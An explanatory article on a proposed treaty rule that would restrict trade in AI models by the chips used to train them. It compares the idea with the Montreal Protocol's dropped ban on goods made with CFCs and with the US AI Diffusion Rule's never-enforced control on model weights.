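# Restricting trade in AI models according to the chips that trained them

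## What it means to treat a model as a product made with controlled chips

Restricting trade in AI models according to the chips that trained them is a proposal for strengthening a future treaty on AI. States that had agreed to control advanced chips would also bar from their markets any model trained on such chips outside the treaty's terms, wherever the training took place. No treaty of this kind exists, and the two nearest precedents were abandoned. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, considered a ban on goods made with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) but dropped it. The United States wrote a rule in January 2025 that covered some models because of the chips used to train them, never enforced it, and rescinded it in November 2026.

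Treaty proposals tend to start from chips because an inspector can count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls chips the substrate of AI development. It argues that monitors would do better to track chips than to search for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a developer can spread one training run over many buildings. The models trained on those chips are much harder to contain.

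### Models, weights and access

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short program that uses them. When a user types a question, the program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

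A model's weights start out random, and training sets their values. The developer's computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that can write code or answer questions. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which AI chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia) perform in huge parallel batches. A large training run needs thousands of chips wired together. When the run ends, the chips stay in the data centre for the next job, and the developer can take the weights elsewhere as a file.

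DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a convenient example because DeepSeek published so much about it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, and the main stage of its training took under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 671 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary consumer hard disk.

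A developer can trade in such a model in two ways. One is to sell access. The customer sends text, the developer's chips run the model and return an answer, and the weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer can cut off a customer at any time. Selling access takes a lot of hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek serves V3 with units of 32 H800 chips to process incoming text and groups of 144 to generate replies.

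The developer can also hand over the weights, either to one buyer under contract or to everybody. A model is called open-weight if the developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with V3, and closed if the developer keeps them. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, run the model, or fine-tune it, which means training it further. This takes chips, but they need not be the kind used for the original training. The paper on Huawei's system describes running DeepSeek's models, which were trained on Nvidia hardware, on Huawei's own processors.

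Renting out chips differs from selling access to a model, though people often call both "access". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains "remote access" in the chip rules as using processors in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. The renter supplies its own code and data, and can train a new model and keep it.

### How much computing goes into a model

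Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. The usual estimate needs only two inputs:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections to the weights takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

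"Active" matters for models like DeepSeek-V3. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks and a router sends each token to only a few of them. As *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes it, the router in V3 picks 8 experts out of 256, so that only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters, about one eighteenth, do any work on a given token. DeepSeek's report confirms the 37 billion and puts the training text at 14.8 trillion tokens. The sum is then

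6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10²⁵, an error large enough to put a model over a legal threshold.

The figure can be checked against the hardware. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for the main stage of training, which implies roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, well within what an H800 can do. Verification proposals rely on the same link between operations and chip-hours. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre would record what its chips did and show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run.

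The formula covers only the main stage of training. DeepSeek spent another 124,000 chip-hours, a little over 4% of its total, on extending the length of text that V3 can handle and on later training to make it useful. That total leaves out earlier research, trial runs and the making of another DeepSeek model, from the R1 series, whose reasoning ability the company transferred to V3 by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). So even for a well-documented model, the compute figure depends on how much of the earlier work and which earlier models are counted.

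### Which chips are "controlled"

Today "controlled" refers mainly to United States export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, lists advanced chips by performance. Under the rule in force since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send listed chips to several groups of countries, including China, and to five more countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand). For China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS starts from a presumption of refusal but considers some less powerful chips case by case. The same rule removed the American control on model weights, leaving controls on chips and computing.

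A treaty could define "controlled" in other ways, and the definition would determine which models a trade restriction covers. It could include chips that a state received on conditions. American law already has a version of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply to sell chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China if, among other things, shipments there stay below half of what American customers get, an independent laboratory tests the chips, and the buyer screens out unauthorised remote users. Those conditions concern the supply of the chips and access to them. A treaty could add a condition about what the chips' owner trains, and the restriction would then apply to a model if its developer broke the terms.

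Smuggled chips seem like a simpler case, because acquiring them was a violation and everything computed on them afterwards results from it. But they are hard to find. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) noted that Nvidia chips under American export controls were on sale in China through grey-market channels. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, broke the controls.

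Rented chips are a difficult case because the hardware may lawfully be in a third country. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, as WilmerHale points out. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Since November, exporters have needed a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies based in China and other restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in American export law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the equivalent as about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. This is not a tight limit, since DeepSeek-V3 took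 2.788 million chip-hours to train, which 750 chips of similar speed could complete in a little over five months of continuous use.

The legality of some past rentals is also disputed. BIS now maintains that some earlier deals needed a licence all along, for instance where a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out this reading in detail. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. A treaty that penalised models trained on unlawfully rented chips would face the same dispute over each model trained under such a deal.

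The widest definition would cover every chip above a performance threshold, whoever owns it. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to begin roughly this way, by naming certain chips as AI chips and excluding the rest. This definition is the easiest to write but the least useful by itself, because the treaty members' own leading models would also come from controlled chips. The treaty would need a second test to distinguish the training runs it had authorised from the rest.

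### Containing an input and being made with it

Trade rules can extend controls on an input to finished goods in two ways. The first is a "contains" rule, which restricts a product because the controlled input is physically inside it. An import ban on 1980s refrigerators that use CFCs as coolant is an example. A customs officer who doubts the paperwork can open the pipes and take a sample.

In the same years, factories washed circuit boards in a CFC solvent to remove solder residue, and the solvent then evaporated. The finished board contained no CFCs and worked exactly like one washed with something else. A ban on importing such boards is a made-with rule, which restricts a product because its maker used a controlled input. A border officer could not easily tell the two kinds of board apart by testing them, so enforcing the rule depends on knowing what happened in the factory.

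Chips can fall under either kind of rule. A server with a controlled processor inside is like the refrigerator, and American law treats it that way. Morrison Foerster describes a "see-through" provision that keeps covered chips under control after a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own product. A trained model is like the circuit board because it doesn't contain the chips used to make it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained on H800s, but the model file runs on other hardware.

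The comparison fails in two ways that affect what a rule on models could achieve. First, each new circuit board used up more solvent, so a lost sale meant less CFC in the air. A developer trains a model once and can then copy it at almost no cost, so refusing the thousandth copy undoes none of the training and can only reduce the money for the next run. Second, the boards themselves were harmless, whereas a model may itself be what the treaty's members fear. A dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer trained it on uncontrolled chips, so states that simply want dangerous models out of their markets should test all models, whatever chips they were trained on.

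### What the rule would be for

The better argument for a made-with rule concerns states that stay outside a treaty. Suppose a group of countries signs one limiting large training runs, and a country with a strong AI industry does not. Developers in the countries that joined, the parties, then train less, later, or under inspection. A developer in the non-party gets advanced chips by purchase, smuggling or rental, trains without limits, and sells access to a better model to customers in the parties' markets. No chip crosses a border in that sale, so a contains rule does not cover it. The income pays for the developer's next training run. Companies in the parties lose business to a rival that their governments have in effect protected from competition, and they press those governments to leave the treaty.

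That fear could stop states from joining at all. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. A made-with rule would reduce the commercial part of that disadvantage. An outsider could still train its model but could not lawfully sell it to the parties' customers. If the parties' markets were large enough, joining might be more profitable than staying out.

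The pressure this would put on an outsider depends on why it trains models and how much it spends. A government that wants a model for its army or intelligence services does not need foreign customers. A company that gives its weights away has already given up the revenue from selling them, though it may earn something by hosting the model. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's official training run at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research. Sales in a large home market could cover a sum like that without any exports. The rule would therefore put the most pressure on companies that spend heavily on closed models and need customers abroad to recover the money.

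Current American policy mostly restricts what reaches China, whereas a made-with rule would restrict what comes out of a non-party. Holland & Knight report that the November control extends to data centres whose customers are outside the restricted countries but train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them. The closest thing to a made-with rule in the November control is a warning, reported by The Vanguard USA, that the Commerce Department could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions.

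Before a made-with rule could do any of this, its drafters would have to decide how much training compute brings a model under the rule, and whether a model counts if only a tenth of its training ran on controlled chips. They would also need a way to prove how a model was trained. Baker and colleagues list two things that any verified agreement on large-scale AI has to establish: that developers produced their models as they claim, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large collections of chips. A country outside the agreement has no duty to help with either. If a developer fine-tunes a restricted model on permitted chips, or distils it into a new one, the drafters must decide whether the result inherits the restriction. World trade law may not allow members to refuse a product because of how it was made. The rule could also be hard to enforce for open-weight models, since by the time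 a government has reached a decision about V3's successor, thousands of its citizens may have the file.

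## How the ozone treaty considered and dropped a ban on goods made with CFCs

The Montreal Protocol committed its parties to cut and eventually end their use of CFCs and halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Countries that stayed out had no such duty, and their factories could in principle have taken over the business that the parties' factories were giving up. Article 4 of the treaty, on trade with non-parties, was meant to prevent this. It addresses trade in the chemicals themselves, then in goods that contain them, and finally in goods made with them but not containing them.

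### What Article 4 restricts

As amended, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required each party to ban trade with non-parties in the five main CFCs and three main halons, which are listed in its Annex A. The ban applied to imports from 1 January 1990 and to exports from 1 January 1993. Non-parties that made CFCs could therefore no longer sell them to parties, and those that made none could no longer buy them from parties.

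Paragraph 3 of the article is a contains rule. It gave the parties until 1 January 1992 to list products containing the Annex A chemicals, and they did so in Nairobi in June 1991. The list, Annex D, has six entries:

- air conditioning units for cars and trucks
- domestic and commercial refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pump equipment
- aerosol products, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
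- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers (part-finished ingredients for plastics such as foam)

Parties that did not object to the list had a year after it took effect to ban imports of these goods from non-parties, except for personal and household effects.

A customs officer needed more than the list in Annex D to identify the goods it covered. A refrigerator falls under the annex only if its coolant or insulation contains one of the controlled chemicals, and a refrigerator without them can look the same from outside. The annex has a column for customs codes, the numbers officers use to classify goods, but the column is blank in the treaty's text. In *Decision III/15*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, the parties asked the treaty's secretariat to find the codes. A code would help an officer find the refrigerators in a cargo, but the officer would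 still have to check whether they contained the chemicals.

Paragraph 4 required the parties to determine by 1 January 1994 whether it was feasible to ban or restrict imports from non-parties of products "produced with, but not containing" the chemicals. They had to list the products only if they decided it was feasible. Parties that did not object to the list would then have a year after it took effect to ban or restrict those imports. Later amendments required the same decision for two more groups of chemicals.

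Article 4 also does not treat all non-parties alike. Under paragraph 9, a state that has joined the treaty still counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. Under paragraph 8, the parties can exempt a non-party from the trade bans if they find that it complies with the treaty's limits and it has submitted data to show this. According to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey had not finished ratifying the treaty's 1990 amendment but had submitted data showing full compliance for 1992. The parties extended their exemption for another year on condition that they submit data showing full compliance for 1993.

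### What the technical panel could and could not detect

In Decision IV/27, adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the treaty's standing group of technical experts, to study the question in paragraph 4. The panel reported in July 1993, and its findings take up about a page of UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993), a document mostly about fire-fighting chemicals.

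The panel saw two ways to identify a product that no longer contained the chemical used to make it. An inspector could look for a trace left behind or visit the factory. The panel thought factory inspections would work only if the exporting companies and their governments cooperated, and those governments would have been ones that had declined to join the treaty.

A limited range of products retained traces of CFCs. Inspectors could screen suspect goods of these types with a portable gas chromatograph, which separates a sample into its component chemicals, and a laboratory could then confirm the result. The most sensitive detectors could register CFCs at parts per billion. But there was no internationally accepted method for sampling or testing, some tests would have destroyed the product, and the panel thought governments might first have to work out what would count as legal proof.

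There was also no agreed level of residue at which a product counted as "made with" CFCs. This was a problem because ordinary air by then contained CFCs, at somewhat under one part per billion. A faint positive reading could have come from the factory or from a warehouse with a leaking refrigerator.

Most goods made with CFCs carried little or no detectable trace of them. The panel judged it neither technically nor economically feasible to tell whether a factory had used CFCs as a solvent to clean electronic or metal parts, or as a release agent (a coating that stops a moulded article from sticking) in making plastics and drugs. It concluded the same about products made with CFCs as a chemical feedstock. The panel suggested that, in theory, the dirt left on a part cleaned with solvent might carry a chemical "fingerprint" of the cleaning, but it knew of no study that had tried to detect one.

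Customs officers would also have needed a way to choose what to test. The panel pointed out that virtually every product in trade might contain a component made with a controlled substance, and that no product code could narrow the search. A car, for instance, might have circuit boards from factories in several countries, some of them parties to the treaty. Goods could also take indirect routes. In UNEP's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1993), a delegation whose country shared a customs union with several developing countries said it could not stop imports of many products that used CFCs. Another delegation answered that other parties had found ways to do it.

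### Whether the ban was impossible or just unnecessary

The panel also had objections unrelated to chemistry, including the ban's timing. If the parties had decided in November 1993 to draw up a list, they could have adopted it in 1994 at the earliest. It might have taken effect late in 1995, with the import ban following a year later. By then developed countries were due to have ended their own consumption of halons (at the start of 1994) and CFCs (at the start of 1996), except for any uses the parties agreed were essential.

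This objection is weaker than it looks, because the ban was aimed at countries with no phase-out date and could have mattered more once all other countries had phased out CFCs. The calendar was persuasive because of the other objection, that the ban had hardly any countries left to target. Virtually all the countries with major manufacturing of these products had already ratified the treaty, and the panel called the number of non-parties with such manufacturing "insignificant".

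That is a narrower claim than saying that few countries remained outside the treaty. The chair of the treaty's fund for developing countries told the working group that about 50 developing countries had yet to join, though she expected many to do so within a year or two. Eight non-parties sent representatives to the Fifth Meeting of the Parties in Bangkok that November: Colombia, Comoros, North Korea, Iraq, Laos, Morocco, Myanmar and Viet Nam. None was then a major exporter of electronics.

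Industry was already giving up CFC-113, the CFC solvent usually used to clean circuit boards. According to UNEP's summary of the panel's work, more than 60 manufacturers from Canada, Germany, Japan, Sweden and the United States had stopped using it in their worldwide operations by May 1993. The panel also noted that non-parties already could not buy the chemicals from parties or sell parties goods that contained them, and it asked whether one more restriction would give non-parties much more reason to join.

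Stephen Andersen, one of the panel's co-chairs, presented these points separately in Bangkok, according to UNEP's report of the meeting. He said that identifying the vast majority of the products was not technically feasible, and that identifying the rest would be so complicated and expensive that he doubted it was economically and administratively feasible. He also argued that, given the phase-out deadlines, additional restrictions would not encourage any more countries to join.

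In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties agreed by consensus that neither a ban nor a lesser restriction was feasible "at this stage", and they asked the panel to review the matter from time to time.

The parties would probably have shelved the ban on goods made with CFCs even if a perfect test had existed. In 1994 they dropped a separate list of products *containing* another group of chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, for reasons other than the difficulty of detection. UNEP's *Decision VI/12* explains that the list would be "of little practical consequence" because the phase-out date for those chemicals had been moved up from 2000 to 1996 and an overwhelming majority of countries had ratified the treaty.

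The panel's two arguments have to be judged separately for AI. The argument that a ban was not needed depended on which countries were outside the treaty in 1993. It would not apply to an AI treaty if a country with a strong AI industry stayed out, which is the situation a made-with rule on models is supposed to address. The argument about detection might still apply, and American law is the best evidence of how strong it is.

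### How the United States taxed and labelled the same goods

The United States had already been taxing such goods for three and a half years when the panel reported that nobody could identify them. In 1989 Congress passed a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, now in sections 4681 and 4682 of the Internal Revenue Code, which took effect in January 1990. American manufacturers paid the tax through the price of their solvent. To stop foreign competitors from escaping it, Congress also taxed imported products made using the chemicals as a material. A panel under the GATT trade agreement had accepted this type of border charge in the 1987 Superfund case.

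Under Treasury regulations, "used as a material" includes a chemical that the factory releases into the air during manufacture, so a circuit board washed with CFCs is taxable even if no CFC remains on it. Congress allowed the Treasury to exempt products made with trivial amounts, but not if a CFC was used to manufacture electronic components, one of the uses that the panel later called undetectable.

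The tax on an imported product is

pounds of chemical used × base rate per pound × ozone-depletion factor.

In 1995 the base rate was $5.35 per pound, and the factor for CFC-113 was 0.8. If a factory had used 0.05 pounds of CFC-113 to make a computer, the importer would have owed 0.05 × $5.35 × 0.8, or about 21 cents.

The hard part was knowing how many pounds of each chemical to count, so the Treasury published a table of taxable imports that gave standard weights for many of them. An importer with sufficient and reliable evidence of the actual weight could use that figure instead, and in some circumstances a letter from the manufacturer was enough. Without such evidence, the importer used the weight in the table, or paid 1% of the product's value on entry if the table had no weight for it. The importer calculated the tax and sent the calculation in with a tax return, and the government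 did not have to test the product or visit the factory.

The defaults also gave importers a reason to ask for a supplier's records only if the supplier used less solvent than the table assumed, because the records would then lower the bill. If the supplier used more, the importer was better off paying the standard amount. The table's rough estimate for each type of product would therefore have undercharged the factories that used the most solvent.

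The United States also required warning labels. Section 611 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990, requires a label on products manufactured with CFCs and other chemicals in the most harmful class. The label must name the chemical and warn that it harms health and the environment by destroying ozone. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied the requirement from 15 May 1993, and imported products had to carry the label by the time they cleared customs.

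To do this the EPA needed a definition of "manufactured with", which the ozone panel would find lacking two months later. It based its definition on what happened in the factory, regardless of residue. A product counted only if its own manufacturer had used the chemical directly and the product had routinely come into contact with it. Use further up the supply chain did not count, so a firm that built computers from purchased CFC-washed boards did not have to label the computers.

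This made the rule manageable, because nobody had to trace every component of every product, but it left a lot out. The EPA also exempted companies that certified they had cut their use of CFC-113 or methyl chloroform as solvents by 95% from 1990 levels.

The panel's finding about detection holds up, because neither American measure relied on detection. Both made an importer or manufacturer within reach of American law responsible for a statement about the factory. But paragraph 4 of the treaty concerned "banning or restricting" imports, and a tax or a compulsory label is arguably a restriction. "Infeasible" was accurate for a ban that customs officers would enforce by examining goods, but it was too strong as a description of all made-with rules, since one of the treaty's largest parties was already operating two of them.

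The American experience also has limits as a precedent. The government collected the tax, but this does not show that importers' figures were right, and the labels were reliable only if the companies printing them were honest. Mistakes also did much less harm than they would under a ban. If the table overstated a factory's use of solvent by half, the importer of a computer made there overpaid by a few cents. Under a ban, the same mistake would shut an innocent manufacturer out of the market and give its government cause for complaint. The tax and the labeling requirement also applied to goods from all countries, including other parties to the treaty, and neither was designed to make countries join.

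### A circuit board and a trained model compared

A circuit board washed with CFCs might retain a tiny amount of the solvent. A model's weights may similarly carry a statistical trace of the type of chip used to train it, but that trace could not show whether the developer had bought the chips legally, rented them or had them smuggled. Under the ozone rule, any use of CFCs by a factory in a country outside the treaty would have been enough to trigger the ban, whereas a rule on models may have to establish both which chips did the training and on what terms the developer held them.

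**Number of producers.** Having fewer producers would make AI models easier to restrict than goods made with CFCs. The panel gave up hope of choosing which goods to test because almost anything might contain a part washed with CFCs. Only an organisation with a large cluster of chips can train a big model from scratch, so a government could start with a short list of developers and investigate each one. The list would grow very quickly if the rule also covered modified versions made by other people.

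A model's training is easier to document than a circuit board's manufacture. An electronics factory had invoices for the solvent it bought, but probably no record of how much it used on each board. A large training run is a single project that lasts for weeks, and the computers running it can log which chips took part and for how long. But those records belong to a developer in a country outside the treaty, and the developer may refuse to show them or may alter them. The panel met the same obstacle with factory inspections.

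A default value could fill part of the gap, as it did for the tax. The default would have to be an assumption about the chips themselves, because the usual estimate of training compute is the same whichever chips were used. It could be a rebuttable presumption that any model above a certain size was trained on controlled chips unless its developer proved otherwise. This would be far harsher than the Treasury's table, because a developer without evidence would be excluded from the market instead of paying a standard charge.

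The American tax depended on an importer declaring the value of goods. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may pay nothing for it, in which case a 1% tax would raise no money. The download also passes no customs post where an official could ask for a declaration or check for a label. However, all unaltered copies of a model are identical, so a government would have to establish only once which chips trained DeepSeek-V3, and anyone could then check by computer whether a given file was the same model. Officials could not apply a finding about one shipment of circuit boards to the next. But the computer check works only for exact copies, and even a little fine-tuning changes the numbers in the file.

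## The US rule that reached model weights through the chips that made them

The US foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with specified US technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain nothing American. It is a made-with rule, like the proposed ban on circuit boards washed with CFCs, but it governs where goods may be sent rather than what may be imported. In January 2025 BIS applied it to model weights, treating the chips in a data centre as the factory and the trained model as its product.

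### How the rule works for chips

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces, cover goods in the United States and American goods abroad. They also have a contains rule, which covers foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. A foreign direct product rule can cover foreign goods with no American content. Section 734.9(h), the version for advanced chips, is a good example of how BIS writes one. Its 2025 text is in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

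The rule has a product scope and a destination scope. To fall within the product scope, an item must be of a listed kind, in this case an advanced chip or a computer containing one, and have one of two links to American technology. Either it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as a chip-design program, or it was made in a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology. The plant also qualifies if only a "major component" of it is such a direct product. The regulations define a major component as equipment essential to making the item. For example, if a Taiwanese factory makes advanced chips with an etching machine that a Japanese company built from listed American technology, the chips are within the product scope.

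The destination scope depends on where the chip is going or who will use it, and on whether the seller knows this. A chip that meets both scopes is "subject to" the regulations, which means that American law applies to it, but not necessarily that the seller needs a licence. Other sections set the licence requirements by item, country and user, list the exceptions, and specify whether officials should lean towards approval or refusal.

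BIS first used this kind of rule on a large scale against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American firms already needed licences to supply Huawei, but a Taiwanese factory could still make its chips. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment, and in August it added other chips made with that equipment, whoever designed them, if Huawei was a party to the sale. Taiwan's TSMC, which made Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying it that September. The rule had this effect because practically every advanced chip factory used American equipment.

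The chip controls that BIS released on 7 October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023) applied the same method to a whole country. Sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in China. BIS added more countries in 2023, and in January 2025 it replaced the list of destinations in section 734.9(h) with the word "worldwide".

### What section 734.9(l) covered

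That last change was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the final days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips. For models, it added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items and created a foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l), that extended the entry to models trained abroad.

Entry 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, about 30 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends training compute as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. BIS chose a high threshold because smaller models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

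Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, because nobody would have reason to steal them. To apply this second exemption, officials would estimate how many operations it took to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. If that number rose above 10²⁶, the threshold would rise to match.

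Section 734.9(l) applied American law to foreign-made model weights if they met the description in 4E091 and were produced by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that was located outside the United States and was itself a controlled chip or server. BIS confirmed that it would count chips, servers and other electronic equipment on its list as major components of a plant. The rule applied to every destination.

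American law applied to the chip because it was made with American technology, and to the model because it was made with the chip. The chip rule's worldwide scope brought more chips, and so more models, under American law. Before 2025, section 734.9(h) would generally not have covered a chip that a Taiwanese factory made for a buyer in Brazil. Afterwards it did, and American law also applied to any large enough model that the buyer trained on the chip.

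Section 734.9(l) applied regardless of how the developer had obtained the chips, so it covered a model trained in Paris on chips bought with the required permits as well as one trained on smuggled chips. It also set no minimum share of training that had to be done on controlled chips. The rule thus used the widest of the possible definitions of a controlled chip and relied on licensing to separate acceptable trade from unacceptable trade. The main test in licensing was the home country of whoever received the weights.

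A developer could classify its own model or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling, but BIS did not set up a system for proving which chips had trained a model. BIS relied on the assumption, which it stated as fact, that nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. In practice this is close to the rebuttable presumption discussed for the ozone rule, but BIS never wrote it down as one or explained how a developer could rebut it.

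### One model taken through the rule

Suppose a Brazilian company trains a closed model at home in 2025. The model has 400 billion active parameters and learns from 60 trillion tokens, which takes

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (60 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Fine-tuning adds another 0.06 × 10²⁶. BIS counted later training towards the total but left out collecting and preparing data, so the total under the rule is 1.5 × 10²⁶. At 400 trillion operations per second for each chip, 40,000 Nvidia H100s could do this much training in about three and a half months.

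Entry 4E091 covers the Brazilian model, which is closed and was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is also well above the 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations we assume it would take to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. The entry would stop covering the Brazilian model, without the company doing anything, if another developer published the weights of a model so capable that matching it would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

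The cluster counts as a controlled plant because the H100 is a listed chip, which the worldwide version of section 734.9(h) makes subject to American law everywhere, including Brazil. Since the cluster is outside the United States, the model it produced is a foreign direct product. The model is subject to the regulations because the rule covers every destination.

The regulations required a licence to send the weights anywhere in the world, with an exception for companies based in 19 places: the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. These companies could receive weights without a licence, even at their offices in most other countries, if they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines. For recipients based anywhere else, BIS would presume that a licence should be refused.

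| What the Brazilian company does | Result under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Sends the weights to a German bank in Frankfurt | No licence needed, if storage is secure |
| Sends them to the German bank's office in India | No licence needed, if storage is secure |
| Sends them to an Argentine bank | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| Gives them to another Brazilian company in the same city | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
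| Sends them to a Chinese company | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| Lets any of these use the model over the internet | No new restriction |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Not covered |

The fourth row follows from the term "transfer (in-country)", which the regulations use for a change of user or use within one foreign country. A Brazilian developer would have needed the US government's permission to transfer its own model to another user in Brazil. Foreign governments understandably disliked this.

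The last two rows matter more for a treaty. Most developers of closed models earn their money by selling access, which the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict. BIS wanted customers around the world to keep using American models, but it worried about losing control of the weights file, because one stolen copy can be copied without limit. A made-with rule meant to deprive an outsider of its foreign customers would have to cover access as well. Oddly, the exemption for publishing also let the Brazilian company give the weights to everyone, including an Argentine bank to which it could not sell them without a licence.

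Section 734.9(l) was a backstop for models that the chip controls in the same rule were supposed to prevent. Those controls would have made this case rare. The regulations measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. BIS would have allowed a country like Brazil a total of 790 million TPP under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The hypothetical cluster would have used four-fifths of that. Approved data centres could get more under a separate programme, but BIS set their allowance about 12 months behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

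### How the rule treated further training

If the German bank fine-tuned the Brazilian model on servers that were not on any control list, the rule would still cover the result. A note to section 734.9(l) included models "further trained or modified" through fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits) or other techniques. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated that switching to uncontrolled hardware for later training would not exempt a model from American law.

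For models that began as published weights, BIS used a numerical limit. A developer could take an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result closed without coming under 4E091, as long as the extra training stayed within the higher of two figures:

- 2 × 10²⁵ operations
- 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model

A quarter of the assumed benchmark of 0.5 × 10²⁶ would be 1.25 × 10²⁵, so the limit would be 2 × 10²⁵. That is about six times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, enough for very heavy modification. If the benchmark rose to 2 × 10²⁶, the limit would rise to 5 × 10²⁵.

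So under the rule, a closed model's origin still counted after any later training, but it stopped counting once the weights were published. That distinction is workable for a government trying to keep unpublished weights secret. It would work badly in a treaty if the developers its drafters most wanted to cover were publishing their weights.

### Non-enforcement, and the guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster attributed the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies, though the complaints concerned the whole system of licences and quotas, not just the part on weights. The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies based in China could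 not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries.

BIS never enforced section 734.9(l), so the section is weak evidence about whether such a rule can work. No foreign developer had to declare which chips it had trained on, and BIS never had to show that a declaration was false. The episode does show that a government with long experience of export control thought it could write the connection between a chip and a model into law in about a paragraph.

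On the day it dropped the rule, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors, China's main alternative to Nvidia chips. It warned that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in breach of American export controls, because Huawei would have needed a licence to have them manufactured with American technology. Anyone using them, in any country, therefore risked violating General Prohibition Ten, according to the guidance. An early version of the announcement said that using the chips anywhere in the world was a violation, but BIS later changed this to a warning about risk.

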